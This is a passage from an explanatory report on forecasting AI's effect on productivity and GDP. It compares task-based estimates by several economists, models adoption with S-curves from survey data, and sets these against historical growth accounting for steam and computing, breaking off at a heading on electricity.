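To make comparisons with other measures easier, Eloundou and colleagues also gave the categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages, so he treated tasks in the 50–90 percent category as exactly half automatable and excluded them, because he was counting only tasks that AI could do more than half of. Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better. Using the scores directly as weights, with no cut-off, gives 38 percent. With E at 40 percent and his other inputs unchanged,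 Acemoglu would have found a TFP gain of 1.4 percent.

By Arnon's measure, AI could do 75.5 percent of office and administrative work and 62.6 percent of computer and mathematical work, but only 8.9 percent of construction work. This share rises with pay up to somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentiles, then falls sharply because executives and medical specialists do less work that AI can take over.

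The scores date from the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Models have improved a great deal since, so even 40 percent probably understates what AI can do in late 2026. But *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that exposure scores measure only technical feasibility, not the legal, economic and social factors that determine whether anyone uses AI for a task. Tasks that only newer models can do may also bring smaller savings than the earlier ones did, so a forecaster who raises E may need to lower F or S.

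Better scores would not end the disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and experienced forecasters. The respondents' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

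### An experiment that leads to 20 percent

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (December 2025), the Yale economist Merali put new experimental results into Acemoglu's formula and estimated a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific, after a screening survey that rejected about 90 percent of applicants. The experiment randomly assigned each participant access to one of 13 AI models or, in the control group, to none.

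Participants worked on tasks from their own profession, such as revising a report on a financial expansion, analysing a marketing test or evaluating supplier contracts. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Graders with more than five years' experience in the field scored the work on a seven-point scale. Acceptable work earned $15, and work graded 5 or higher earned $30.

Before bonuses, participants with AI earned 81.3 percent more per minute than those without it, because they worked faster. AI also raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91, and with bonuses included, participants who had it earned 146 percent more per minute. Most of the gain was in analysis and writing, where AI added $1.58 a minute to total earnings. In tasks that required several steps with outside tools, it added $0.34 a minute, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since participants had only a chat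 window with limited tool access, this result is poor evidence about models that work as agents.

Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. Merali attributes 56 percent of this improvement to more computing power in training and the rest to better algorithms, though the split is uncertain because the estimate for computing is not statistically significant. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone earned average quality grades above 6. But people using those models got about 4.3, the same as people using much weaker ones, so they evidently made the models' drafts worse.

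To estimate the effect on the economy, Merali keeps Acemoglu's values for E and L. F becomes 1, on the grounds that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. S starts at 81.3 percent and grows as task times fall by 8 percent a year for five years, to the midpoint of the decade:

S = 1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751

g = 0.199 × 1 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

This is 28 times Acemoglu's result. Changing one input at a time shows where the difference comes from.

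| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.7% | |
| All exposed tasks worth automating | 3.1% | 4.3 times |
| Saving from Merali's experiment | 9.2% | 3.0 times |
| Five more years of model progress | 19.9% | 2.2 times |

The largest step is removing the 23 percent filter. That figure fits language models poorly because it describes computer vision at fixed costs. But removing the filter raises the figure to 100 percent, which is too high, because a firm that adopts AI also has to connect it to its own systems, train staff and check the output. These costs may be far larger than the price of running the model.

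The 81.3 percent comes from skilled professionals doing short, self-contained tasks, and Merali applies it to every exposed task in the economy. Extrapolating the 8 percent is also a bold assumption, though there is a case for expecting further gains. In economists Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first and gains later as the machines improve faster than people do. But Merali's trend may be too steep, because the analysis treats the control group as having a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Part of the trend may therefore reflect the effect of having AI at all, which the 81.3 percent already includes.

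More seriously, Merali uses an increase in output per hour where the formula requires a cost saving. Someone who produces 175 percent more per hour needs 64 percent less time for the same work, and no saving can exceed 100 percent. Setting S to 64 percent lowers the gain from 19.9 to 7.2 percent. If only 23 percent of exposed tasks were worth automating, the gain would be 1.7 percent. The distinction hardly matters for Acemoglu's inputs, since a 27 percent increase in output per hour is a 21 percent saving in time.

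### When the change is large

Whether 7 or 20 percent is closer to the truth depends partly on how buyers respond when some tasks become much cheaper. Hulten's theorem leaves this out because it is exact only for very small changes. For larger ones, economists need the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers shift towards whatever has become cheaper. A standard formula is

G = (1 − w + w × m^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)) − 1

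Here G is the rise in TFP, w is the share of GDP that goes to labour in the affected tasks, m is the multiple by which that labour becomes more productive, and σ is the elasticity. When σ = 1, the formula becomes m^w − 1. Merali's inputs are w = 11.3 percent and m = 2.75, while Acemoglu's are w = 2.6 percent and m = 1.27.

| How buyers respond | Elasticity | Merali's inputs | Acemoglu's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
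| Use tasks in fixed proportions | 0 | 7.8% | 0.56% |
| Keep spending shares constant | 1 | 12.2% | 0.63% |
| Spend a larger share on the cheaper tasks | 2 | 19.9% | 0.70% |

The choice makes little difference to Acemoglu's estimate, so the objection that Hulten's theorem fails for large changes is weak against his estimate but strong against Merali's. Merali's 20 percent is right only if buyers want so much more of the cheaper work that total spending on it rises. That can happen with software, which has many uses people would pay for at a lower price. It is less likely for tasks inside a single job, because writing reports faster is of limited use to an inspector who still has to drive to each house. Merali's other inputs therefore support something like 8 to 12 percent, before any allowance for tasks that aren't worth automating. Models of such bottlenecks can produce even lower figures.

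### Other forecasts on the same inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, accept Acemoglu's formula but dispute his reading of the evidence. They set E at 60 percent, based on a study that rated human abilities instead of tasks. They raise F to 50 percent by assuming that computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, which would make many more tasks worth automating within a decade. They set S at 40 percent after adding a third experiment, on programmers, that Acemoglu had excluded as too narrow.

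g = 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year when they use the lowest and highest values they consider plausible. The width of the range is perhaps more informative than the middle. The 60 percent is their weakest input, because it is a share of work and they assume that the share of GDP is about the same.

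Arnon keeps F, the share of exposed tasks worth automating, at 23 percent for now, so AI affects just under 10 percent of current GDP. That share rises to around 15 percent over two decades, as exposed industries grow faster than others and more tasks become worth automating. The labour saving rises from 25 to 40 percent over the same period. After multiplying by an adoption rate, Arnon estimates that AI raises TFP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s. Including tasks of which AI could do less than half would raise the 2075 figure to 4.4 percent.

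Economists at the OECD estimate AI's productivity gains separately for each industry. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) combined the savings measured in experiments with each industry's exposure to AI and several assumptions about adoption. They then used a general equilibrium model to trace how cheaper output in one industry lowers costs in others, and how demand moves between them. They estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points in annual TFP growth over ten years. Their later paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered 65 American industries and estimated a gain of up to 0.9 points a year, with the largest effects in knowledge-intensive services.

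Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani estimate that AI could automate about 25 percent of work tasks in advanced economies and raise American labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. They assume widespread adoption over that decade and expect workers to spend some of the time they save on new tasks. Under the task formula, a 15 percent rise in labour productivity would require an average saving of about 60 percent across the tasks AI could automate.

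Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025) used 100,000 conversations between people and its model Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and by these estimates AI cut the time by about 80 percent. The paper assumed that AI would save no time on tasks missing from the sample and that the whole American economy would adopt current models over ten years. Under these assumptions, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and its own product made the estimates, although in a test on 1,000 software tasks Claude was only slightly worse than developers at ranking tasks by how long they would take.

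### What capital adds

Some of these figures are for TFP and others for labour productivity, which also rises when each worker has more capital. When AI raises TFP, investment becomes more profitable and firms add equipment. If capital eventually grows in step with output, labour productivity rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 0.64, the value Anthropic gives, 1 percent more TFP means about 1.6 percent more output per hour.

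The OECD reports both measures, and its estimates fit this rule, with 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP corresponding to 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity. Goldman Sachs reports a gain in labour productivity and says the effect on GDP depends on there being enough capital to support it. Anthropic likewise assumes that investment responds, and derives a TFP gain of 1.1 points from its labour productivity gain of 1.8 points. Aghion and Bunel estimate only TFP. Arnon does too, and gives the same 1.5 percent for GDP. Merali calls the 20 percent a gain in GDP, but the formula gives a gain in TFP.

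The table gives all the estimates on both measures, in percentage points a year. Figures marked "≈" are conversions that use a labour share of 0.64. The others are the forecasters' own, except that ten-year totals have been divided by ten.

| Forecast | E | F | S | TFP | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 | ≈ 0.1 |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising | 25%, rising to 40% | 0.15 | ≈ 0.2 |
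| OECD, 2024 | By industry | Adoption scenarios | From experiments | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 | ≈ 1.1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 25% | Widespread adoption | About 60%, implied | ≈ 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | Tasks in its sample | 100% | About 80% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Merali | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 2.0 | ≈ 3.1 |

Most of these figures are for the United States, and the effect on world GDP would be smaller. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, another OECD paper, gives 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth for the most exposed G7 countries and up to 50 percent less for several others. Goldman Sachs expects 0.7 to 1.3 points in most emerging economies, where more people work in farming and construction.

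Goldman Sachs calculates that gains of this size could eventually raise world GDP by as much as 15 percent. Its 2023 forecast was 7 percent, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). But Briggs and Kodnani expect a smaller net effect, because their baseline already includes some technological progress. For the United States, they add only 0.4 percentage points to their forecast of GDP growth by 2034.

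### Savings on a task and savings in a job

The early experiments tested tools that are now several years old. Customer service agents with an AI assistant completed 14 percent more tasks, and programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a JavaScript assignment 56 percent faster. Arnon's average saving of 25 percent rests largely on studies like these. It also mixes cost savings with other outcomes that are useful to employers. In a 2025 experiment on his list, Jabarian and Henkel had an AI voice agent conduct job interviews, and 17 percent more candidates started work.

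Productivity gains from AI tend to be smaller in more realistic settings. Del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues found gains of roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, and generally less in studies of ordinary workplaces. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

Part of the explanation is that AI speeds up only some tasks. If it halves the time for tasks that fill 30 percent of a working week, the whole week's work takes 15 percent less time. The task formula accounts for this by weighting tasks, but it omits the time people spend checking and correcting AI's output. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what users do after a conversation ends, and cites a trial in which AI saved developers no time on complete software features. Claude also fails at some tasks, and accounting for those failures cut Anthropic's estimate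 of 1.8 points by about half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

Company-level evidence is weaker still. ENS (2026), a review from the École normale supérieure in Paris, cites a survey in which managers reported no change in sales per employee over three years, while the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent in the third year. But sales per employee is a crude measure, and a firm counts as a user even if only a few of its staff use AI.

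Forecasters may also overstate the total productivity gain if they extend the gains of the first, most exposed firms to everyone else, since firms that adopt AI later may gain less (Agyekum, 2026, *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*). Agyekum has built a method to test this but has so far applied it only to synthetic data, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The best argument for a larger gain is that most firms have added AI to their existing way of working instead of reorganising around it. Anthropic points out that earlier technologies produced their largest gains after firms had reorganised, which a half-hour experiment can't capture. This argument is plausible, but it only supports a larger gain later.

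### New products and research

Acemoglu lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity: automating more tasks, helping people with the tasks they keep, making machines better at tasks they already do, and creating new tasks. His calculation covers the first two. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same list to examine why he estimates a much smaller effect than other economists do.

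Arnon also leaves out new products and tasks, changes in quality, and effects on innovation. He notes that quality could rise or fall and that the effect on innovation could be positive or negative, so these omissions don't all make his estimate too low.

AI-assisted research is probably the most important omission. Cheaper tasks raise the level of GDP once, but a faster flow of inventions could raise its growth rate for as long as it lasts. Aghion and Bunel therefore describe their estimate as a possible lower bound, and Merali makes a similar point. But Aghion and Bunel also caution that someone still has to test in a laboratory the millions of new materials an AI system can propose, and that the timing of any gains is highly uncertain.

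If AI-assisted research added even 0.2 percentage points to annual growth from 2030 onwards, GDP in 2040 would be about 2 percent higher. That is nearly three times the gain Acemoglu expects over a decade from AI making tasks cheaper.

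## Turning adoption rates into a path of output over time

AI raises output by making tasks cheaper, but only where people use it, so a forecast for 2040 needs a measure of current use and an assumption about how fast it will grow. The most widely quoted measure is the share of firms that use AI. Multiplying that share by a productivity gain doesn't give the increase in output, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot a question each week or the whole staff uses AI all day.

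### From firms to hours

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest surveys and found higher use among large firms, at 40.7 percent for those with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24 percent for those with fewer than 50.

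Allen (2026) points out in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that those small firms make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of workers. Weighting each firm by its number of employees corrects for this. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) applied this weighting to Census data from the winter of 2025–26 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the adoption rate rose from 18 to 32 percent.

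A November 2025 survey of American executives, also weighted by employment, gives 78 percent. The definition of AI explains part of the gap. According to Goldschlag in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey covered technologies from language models to robots and autonomous vehicles. For language models alone, the figure is 54 percent. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use. The Census figures also have a weakness, since only about 10 percent of businesses responded.

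Surveys of workers come closer to measuring what a forecaster needs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Its survey also listed the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them, and no task had more than 70 percent. The reported distribution implies that workers use AI for roughly 20 percent of the tasks they do.

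People who use AI for a task may use it for only part of the time the task takes. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same survey, reports that AI assisted 6.3 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Users also estimated how many more hours they would have needed without AI, which came to 2.2 percent of all work hours. Each assisted hour therefore saved about 0.35 hours, so by their own account people produced about 35 percent more per hour while using AI.

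The table shows what happens when a forecaster multiplies that 35 percent by each measure of adoption.

| What the measure counts (United States) | Rate | Period | Rate × 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 24.6% | Autumn 2026 | 8.6% |
| Firms weighted by employment, Census | 32% | Winter 2025–26 | 11.2% |
| Firms weighted by employment, executives | 78% | November 2025 | 27.3% |
| Workers using generative AI for work | 45% | May 2026 | 15.8% |
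| Workers using it daily | 12% | November 2025 | 4.2% |
| Tasks workers use it for | About 20% | August 2025–May 2026 | 7% |
| Work hours assisted | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |

Only the last result is valid, because the 35 percent is a gain per assisted hour. Multiplying it by the share of workers who use AI overstates the gain sevenfold. Each of the other measures would need its own estimate of the gain, such as the average gain per worker who uses AI at all.

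Even surveys that count the same thing can disagree. Goldschlag cites 2025 polls in which 19 percent (Gallup) and 21 percent (Pew) of workers said they used AI at work, about half the rate Bick and colleagues found late that year. If the lower rates are right, the hours figure is probably too high as well.

### What company usage data add

AI companies record what people do with their products, so researchers who use these records don't have to rely on people's memories. But the records don't cover people who don't use AI. If 15 percent of conversations are about editing, most editors may use AI, or a few may use it constantly.

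Bick and colleagues show how to use such data. If every task takes about the same number of conversations, the gain for the whole economy is

gain = a × (c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + cₙgₙ)

where a is the share of all work that people do with AI, c is a task's share of conversations and g is the productivity gain on that task. Company records supply c. A forecaster has to get a from a survey.

The values of c are also doubtful. The shares of AI use by task in the worker survey correlate at only 0.11 with OpenAI's data, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. One reason is that the software sorting conversations by task usually can't identify the user's job. It classifies more than 15 percent of OpenAI's conversations as editing written material, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that include that task. Many of those users were probably editing as part of another task,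 such as writing a legal brief or a research report.

Company data support the finding that use is shallow. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, matched about 790,000 work-related conversations to occupations and found that only 0.4 percent of occupations showed AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks. An earlier study of Anthropic's data found 4 percent. Both studies used conversations with models that are now old.

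### The S-curve

Use of a new technology typically grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. Forecasters often describe this with a logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

A(t) is adoption in year t. K is the ceiling, where adoption eventually settles. The midpoint m is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r is the speed. Adoption takes 4.4/r years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling.

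Suppose that AI assists 6.3 percent of American work hours in 2026 and will eventually assist 40 percent, about the share of GDP that Arnon considers exposed. Each assisted hour produces 35 percent more, all the time saved goes into extra output, and investment keeps up. GDP is then 14 percent higher at full adoption. With the starting level and the ceiling fixed, choosing a midpoint also determines the speed:

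r = ln(K / A(2026) − 1) / (m − 2026)

A midpoint of 2032 gives a speed of 0.28, and a midpoint of 2037 gives 0.15.

| Year | Hours assisted, midpoint 2032 | GDP uplift | Hours assisted, midpoint 2037 | GDP uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6.3% | 2.2% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| 2030 | 14.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| 2035 | 27.9% | 9.8% | 17.0% | 5.9% |
| 2040 | 36.1% | 12.6% | 24.5% | 8.6% |

The five-year delay lowers GDP in 2040 by about 4 percent of its no-AI level. The gap narrows afterwards because both paths end at 14 percent. With the earlier midpoint, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at about 0.9 percentage points around 2032 and falls to 0.3 points by 2040.

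These uplifts are relative to GDP in a world that never had AI. Relative to a baseline where AI use stays at its 2026 level, the 2040 gains would be about 10 and 6 percent.

Recent growth fits the earlier midpoint better. The share of hours assisted rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in about a year and a half, which implies a midpoint of 2031 or 2032 if the ceiling is 40 percent. But the same two figures fit other ceilings equally well. With a ceiling of 20 percent of hours, the curve reaches nearly 20 percent by 2040, and the uplift is 7 percent. With a ceiling of 80 percent, it reaches 69 percent, and the uplift is 24 percent. Data from the early part of an S-curve give little information about where it will level off, so the ceiling, the most important number in the calculation, is a judgement about which work people will eventually do with AI.

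Changes in survey questions can also distort the measured speed of adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI use in "producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). When it began asking about "any business function", the measured rate jumped from about 10 to 17 percent. A curve fitted through both series would show the new wording as a sudden burst of adoption. The series may break again, because since October 19, 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

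### What sets the ceiling and the speed

In Bick and colleagues' model, workers use AI for a task when the gain exceeds what they give up, which includes the price of the AI and the effort of learning to use it and getting permission.

Regulation and confidentiality mainly affect the ceiling on adoption. Medical secretaries do a lot of work that AI could speed up, and their exposure scores predict that 61 percent would use it, but only 17 percent do. Receptionists and bank tellers also use AI far less than predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, rigid procedures and limited technical skills limit these workers' use of AI. If so, the ceiling could rise with new rules or with systems that keep patient data private.

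Reliability also affects the ceiling, because people have to check work that is often wrong. Somerstep and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, an open model that others have since surpassed, on simulated office work. It usually followed the right sequence of steps but made only about 60 percent of the required calls to other software correctly. Better reliability would raise the ceiling by making AI usable for tasks where mistakes are expensive.

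Skills have more to do with the speed of adoption. The task explains only 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Also accounting for differences between workers raises this to 44 percent, and age, sex, race and education explain very little of the increase. Experience seems to matter more. Workers who use AI for 10 percentage points more of their other tasks are about 5 to 7 points more likely to use it for any given task. Bick and colleagues tried to separate learning from enthusiasm by looking at workers whose other tasks happen to suit AI. Their method assumes that enthusiastic workers don't end up with such tasks more often than others in similar occupations, which is hard to verify. If using AI for some tasks does teach workers to use it for others, training could speed up adoption considerably. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* cites a survey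 in which only 36 percent of workers felt properly trained.

Even after adopting AI, firms may need to invest in new software and reorganise work before output rises. Goldschlag describes a 2025 study of American manufacturers by McElheran and colleagues, who found that AI reduced labour productivity at first and improved performance later. A forecaster can allow for this delay by adding a lag between adoption and output. A two-year lag would lower the 2040 uplifts in the example from 12.6 to 11.8 percent and from 8.6 to 7.5 percent.

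### Extending the curve to other countries

A forecast can probably use similar adoption curves for rich countries. In Canada, 12.2 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the second quarter of 2025, according to Agyekum, when the comparable American figure was a little under 10 percent. The Canadian share reached 19.2 percent a year later.

For poorer countries, forecasters usually start from the mix of jobs. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave each occupation an exposure score and averaged the scores for 141 countries, weighted by share of employment. Luxembourg scored highest, at 0.37, and Burundi lowest, at 0.14. Most of the variation comes from office and professional work, which makes up 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique.

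Weighting by employment is misleading for a GDP forecast, because office workers earn more than farmers and account for more of GDP. Office workers earn 30 percent of all wages in India, compared with 74 percent in the United States. If a forecaster scales down the American uplift in proportion to office work and assumes that India follows the later midpoint, weighting by employment gives an Indian uplift of 2.0 percent in 2040 (8.6 × 14/61). Weighting by wages gives 3.5 percent (8.6 × 30/74).

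Actual use varies far more across countries than exposure. Murugan and colleagues found that 0.10 higher exposure is associated with 12 times as much use of Claude per working-age person, and with a share of people using generative AI, as estimated by Microsoft, that is 19 percentage points higher. Luxembourg's exposure is 2.6 times Burundi's, but the fitted relationship implies nearly 300 times as much use of Claude.

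Jobs alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. More exposed countries are also richer, and national income explains 77 percent of the variation in exposure, so the link between exposure and use partly reflects who can afford AI and has a good internet connection. The exposure index doesn't measure internet access, electricity or how well models handle local languages. A forecaster could reasonably set a country's ceiling from its job mix and use access to decide how many years its midpoint comes after the American one. Applying today's gap in use to 2040 would assume that access doesn't improve.

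The index also has no figure for China, which produces about a fifth of world output at PPP. A world forecast based on the index needs a separate estimate for China, where an error would affect the result most.

### Do adopters become more productive?

Firms that use AI are more productive than firms that don't, but many were more productive before they adopted it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI.

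Suppose firms that adopt AI go from producing 115 units per hour to 120, while other firms produce 100. If nothing else changed, AI raised the adopters' hourly output by about 4 percent. Comparing adopters with other firms would instead give a gain of 20 percent, and applying that figure to every firm as adoption spreads would overstate the gain almost fivefold.

The method Agyekum has tested on synthetic data avoids this by comparing changes in productivity between firms that had different shares of their payroll in exposed jobs before ChatGPT came out. If one group's productivity grew by 0.6 percentage points more than another's, and its adoption rate was 10 points higher, the implied gain for the extra adopters is 6 percent. This assumes that exposure affects productivity only through AI. Remote work is an obvious problem, because many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home.

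Experiments avoid selection bias because researchers decide who gets the tool. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that in field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer, programmers with access to an AI coding assistant submitted about 26 percent more code changes a week. This is good evidence that AI speeds up coding, but it doesn't show how much more the companies sold.

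Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of the firms they surveyed used AI, but 89 percent of executives reported that it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. Some of those firms may only have been trying it out. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of American firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. A forecaster who counts trials as full use may see how little output has changed and wrongly conclude that AI has no effect where people use it heavily.

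The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, and the Americans among them expect 2.25 percent. The American figure is about 0.75 percentage points a year, close to the example's path with the 2032 midpoint. But it is a forecast, and most of the executives have seen no effect so far.

### Better models and saved time

The example keeps the gain per assisted hour at 35 percent until 2040, although models keep improving. If the gain grew by 3 percent a year, to 53 percent, the uplift would be 19 percent with the earlier midpoint and 13 percent with the later one.

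The worker survey shows no such growth yet. The survey team earlier estimated that workers were 33 percent more productive in each hour they used AI, almost the same as the figure for mid-2026 (Bloomberg Law, *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows*, 2025, reported the earlier estimate). But the survey would probably miss a large improvement. Its highest answer for time saved is "more than 4 additional hours", according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, so someone whose weekly saving rises from 5 hours to 15 gives the same answer both times. New users may also gain less than experienced ones, which would hold down the average.

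Better models also raise adoption, because they make more tasks worth doing with AI. Recent growth in adoption already reflects improving models, so a forecaster who fits a curve to it and then adds extra growth for better models would count that effect twice.

Time saved becomes output only if people use it to produce something. A worker who finishes a report an hour early may start another one, take a longer break or wait for a colleague's approval. According to SmartBrief, the survey team estimated that saving 1.6 percent of work hours in early 2025 raised labour productivity by 1.3 percent.

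The executives' forecasts imply a bigger loss. They expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over three years but output by only 0.8 percent, because they also expect to employ 0.7 percent fewer people. If the same share of the productivity gain became output in the worked example, the 2040 uplift would fall from 12.6 to 7.2 percent with the earlier midpoint, and from 8.6 to 4.9 percent with the later one. This is probably too pessimistic for the whole economy, since many of the people those firms no longer employ will find work elsewhere. How quickly they find it and how productive they are in their new jobs affect GDP in 2040 about as much as a five-year difference in adoption timing.

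## What steam, electricity and computing imply for AI forecasts

Economists have measured how much earlier technologies added to productivity growth, so a forecaster can check whether there is any precedent for AI adding, for example, 1.5 percentage points a year. The same studies record how large the railways and the computer industry became, which is the closest historical test for a forecast of the AI sector's share of GDP.

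Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples of general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that most industries use, that keep improving and that prompt further inventions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI meets all three conditions, and this is hard to dispute. But the label alone is of little use for forecasting. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) point out that waterwheels, lasers and flexible manufacturing also meet the most careful published criteria, and they worry that the concept is being applied too broadly. A technology can also meet the conditions and still add almost nothing to growth for decades, as steam did.

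### Growth accounting

Growth accounting divides the growth of output per hour among its sources. A new technology can contribute in three ways. The industry that produces it becomes more efficient, its users get more equipment per worker, and users may also raise their own TFP by reorganising around the equipment. As a formula,

contribution = w × a + s × k + u

where w is the producing industry's sales divided by GDP (the weight in Hulten's theorem) and a is that industry's TFP growth. The technology's equipment earns a share s of national income, and k is the growth of that equipment per hour worked. The last term, u, is the extra TFP growth among users.

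*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) applied the method to information technology (IT) in American businesses outside farming. Between 1995 and 2004, computers, software and communication equipment earned about 5.9 percent of income. Capital deepening in this equipment added 0.78 percentage points to annual growth, which implies that the equipment grew by about 13 percent a year per hour worked. Chipmakers' sales equalled only 0.8 percent of output, but their TFP grew by roughly 46 percent a year, which added another 0.37 points. Other IT producers added 0.35 points, bringing the total to 1.50.

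That total leaves out u, which nobody can observe directly. TFP growth in the rest of the economy is a residual, so it includes better management, other inventions and data errors as well as any gains from using computers.

Growth accounting estimates a technology's contribution to growth, but it can't show how much slower growth would have been without the technology, as Crafts (2003) explains in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. Firms that bought computers might otherwise have bought different equipment, and the computers may have led them to buy other equipment too.

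The table gives estimates by Crafts for Britain and by Byrne and colleagues for the United States, in percentage points of annual labour productivity growth. Both sets of estimates exclude user TFP.

| Technology and period | TFP in the producing industry | Capital deepening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, 1760–1800 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Steam, 1800–30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Steam, 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
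| Steam, 1850–70 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Steam, 1870–1910 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| IT, 1974–95 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| IT, 1995–2004 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| IT, 2004–12 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The gap between steam and computing is slightly exaggerated because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. Crafts estimates that this adjustment raises IT's measured contribution by a little under 0.2 points a year compared with traditional methods.

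### Steam

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam didn't match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. Steam engines then made up only about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. Water remained cheaper for many uses, because Watt's engine burned two and a half times as much coal per horsepower as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. In 1870, mines and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, and farming and most services used hardly any.

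Crafts estimates the TFP part from cost savings, much as forecasters use the task formula for AI. In 1900 prices, a horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the saving of £3.9 by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Over 40 years that comes to about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Railways contributed more than stationary engines until 1870. Britain built them quickly, and by 1855 their capital stock equalled 30 percent of GDP. Railways added 0.26 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, out of steam's total of 0.38, but only 0.07 a year after 1870, when the building boom was over.

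None of these figures includes gains among steam's users. Crafts argues that such gains were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other forms of power. The gains may have been larger later, when better engines helped manufacturers concentrate in cities. Including them would raise steam's contribution in the late nineteenth century but wouldn't make it peak earlier.

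### Electricity in factories

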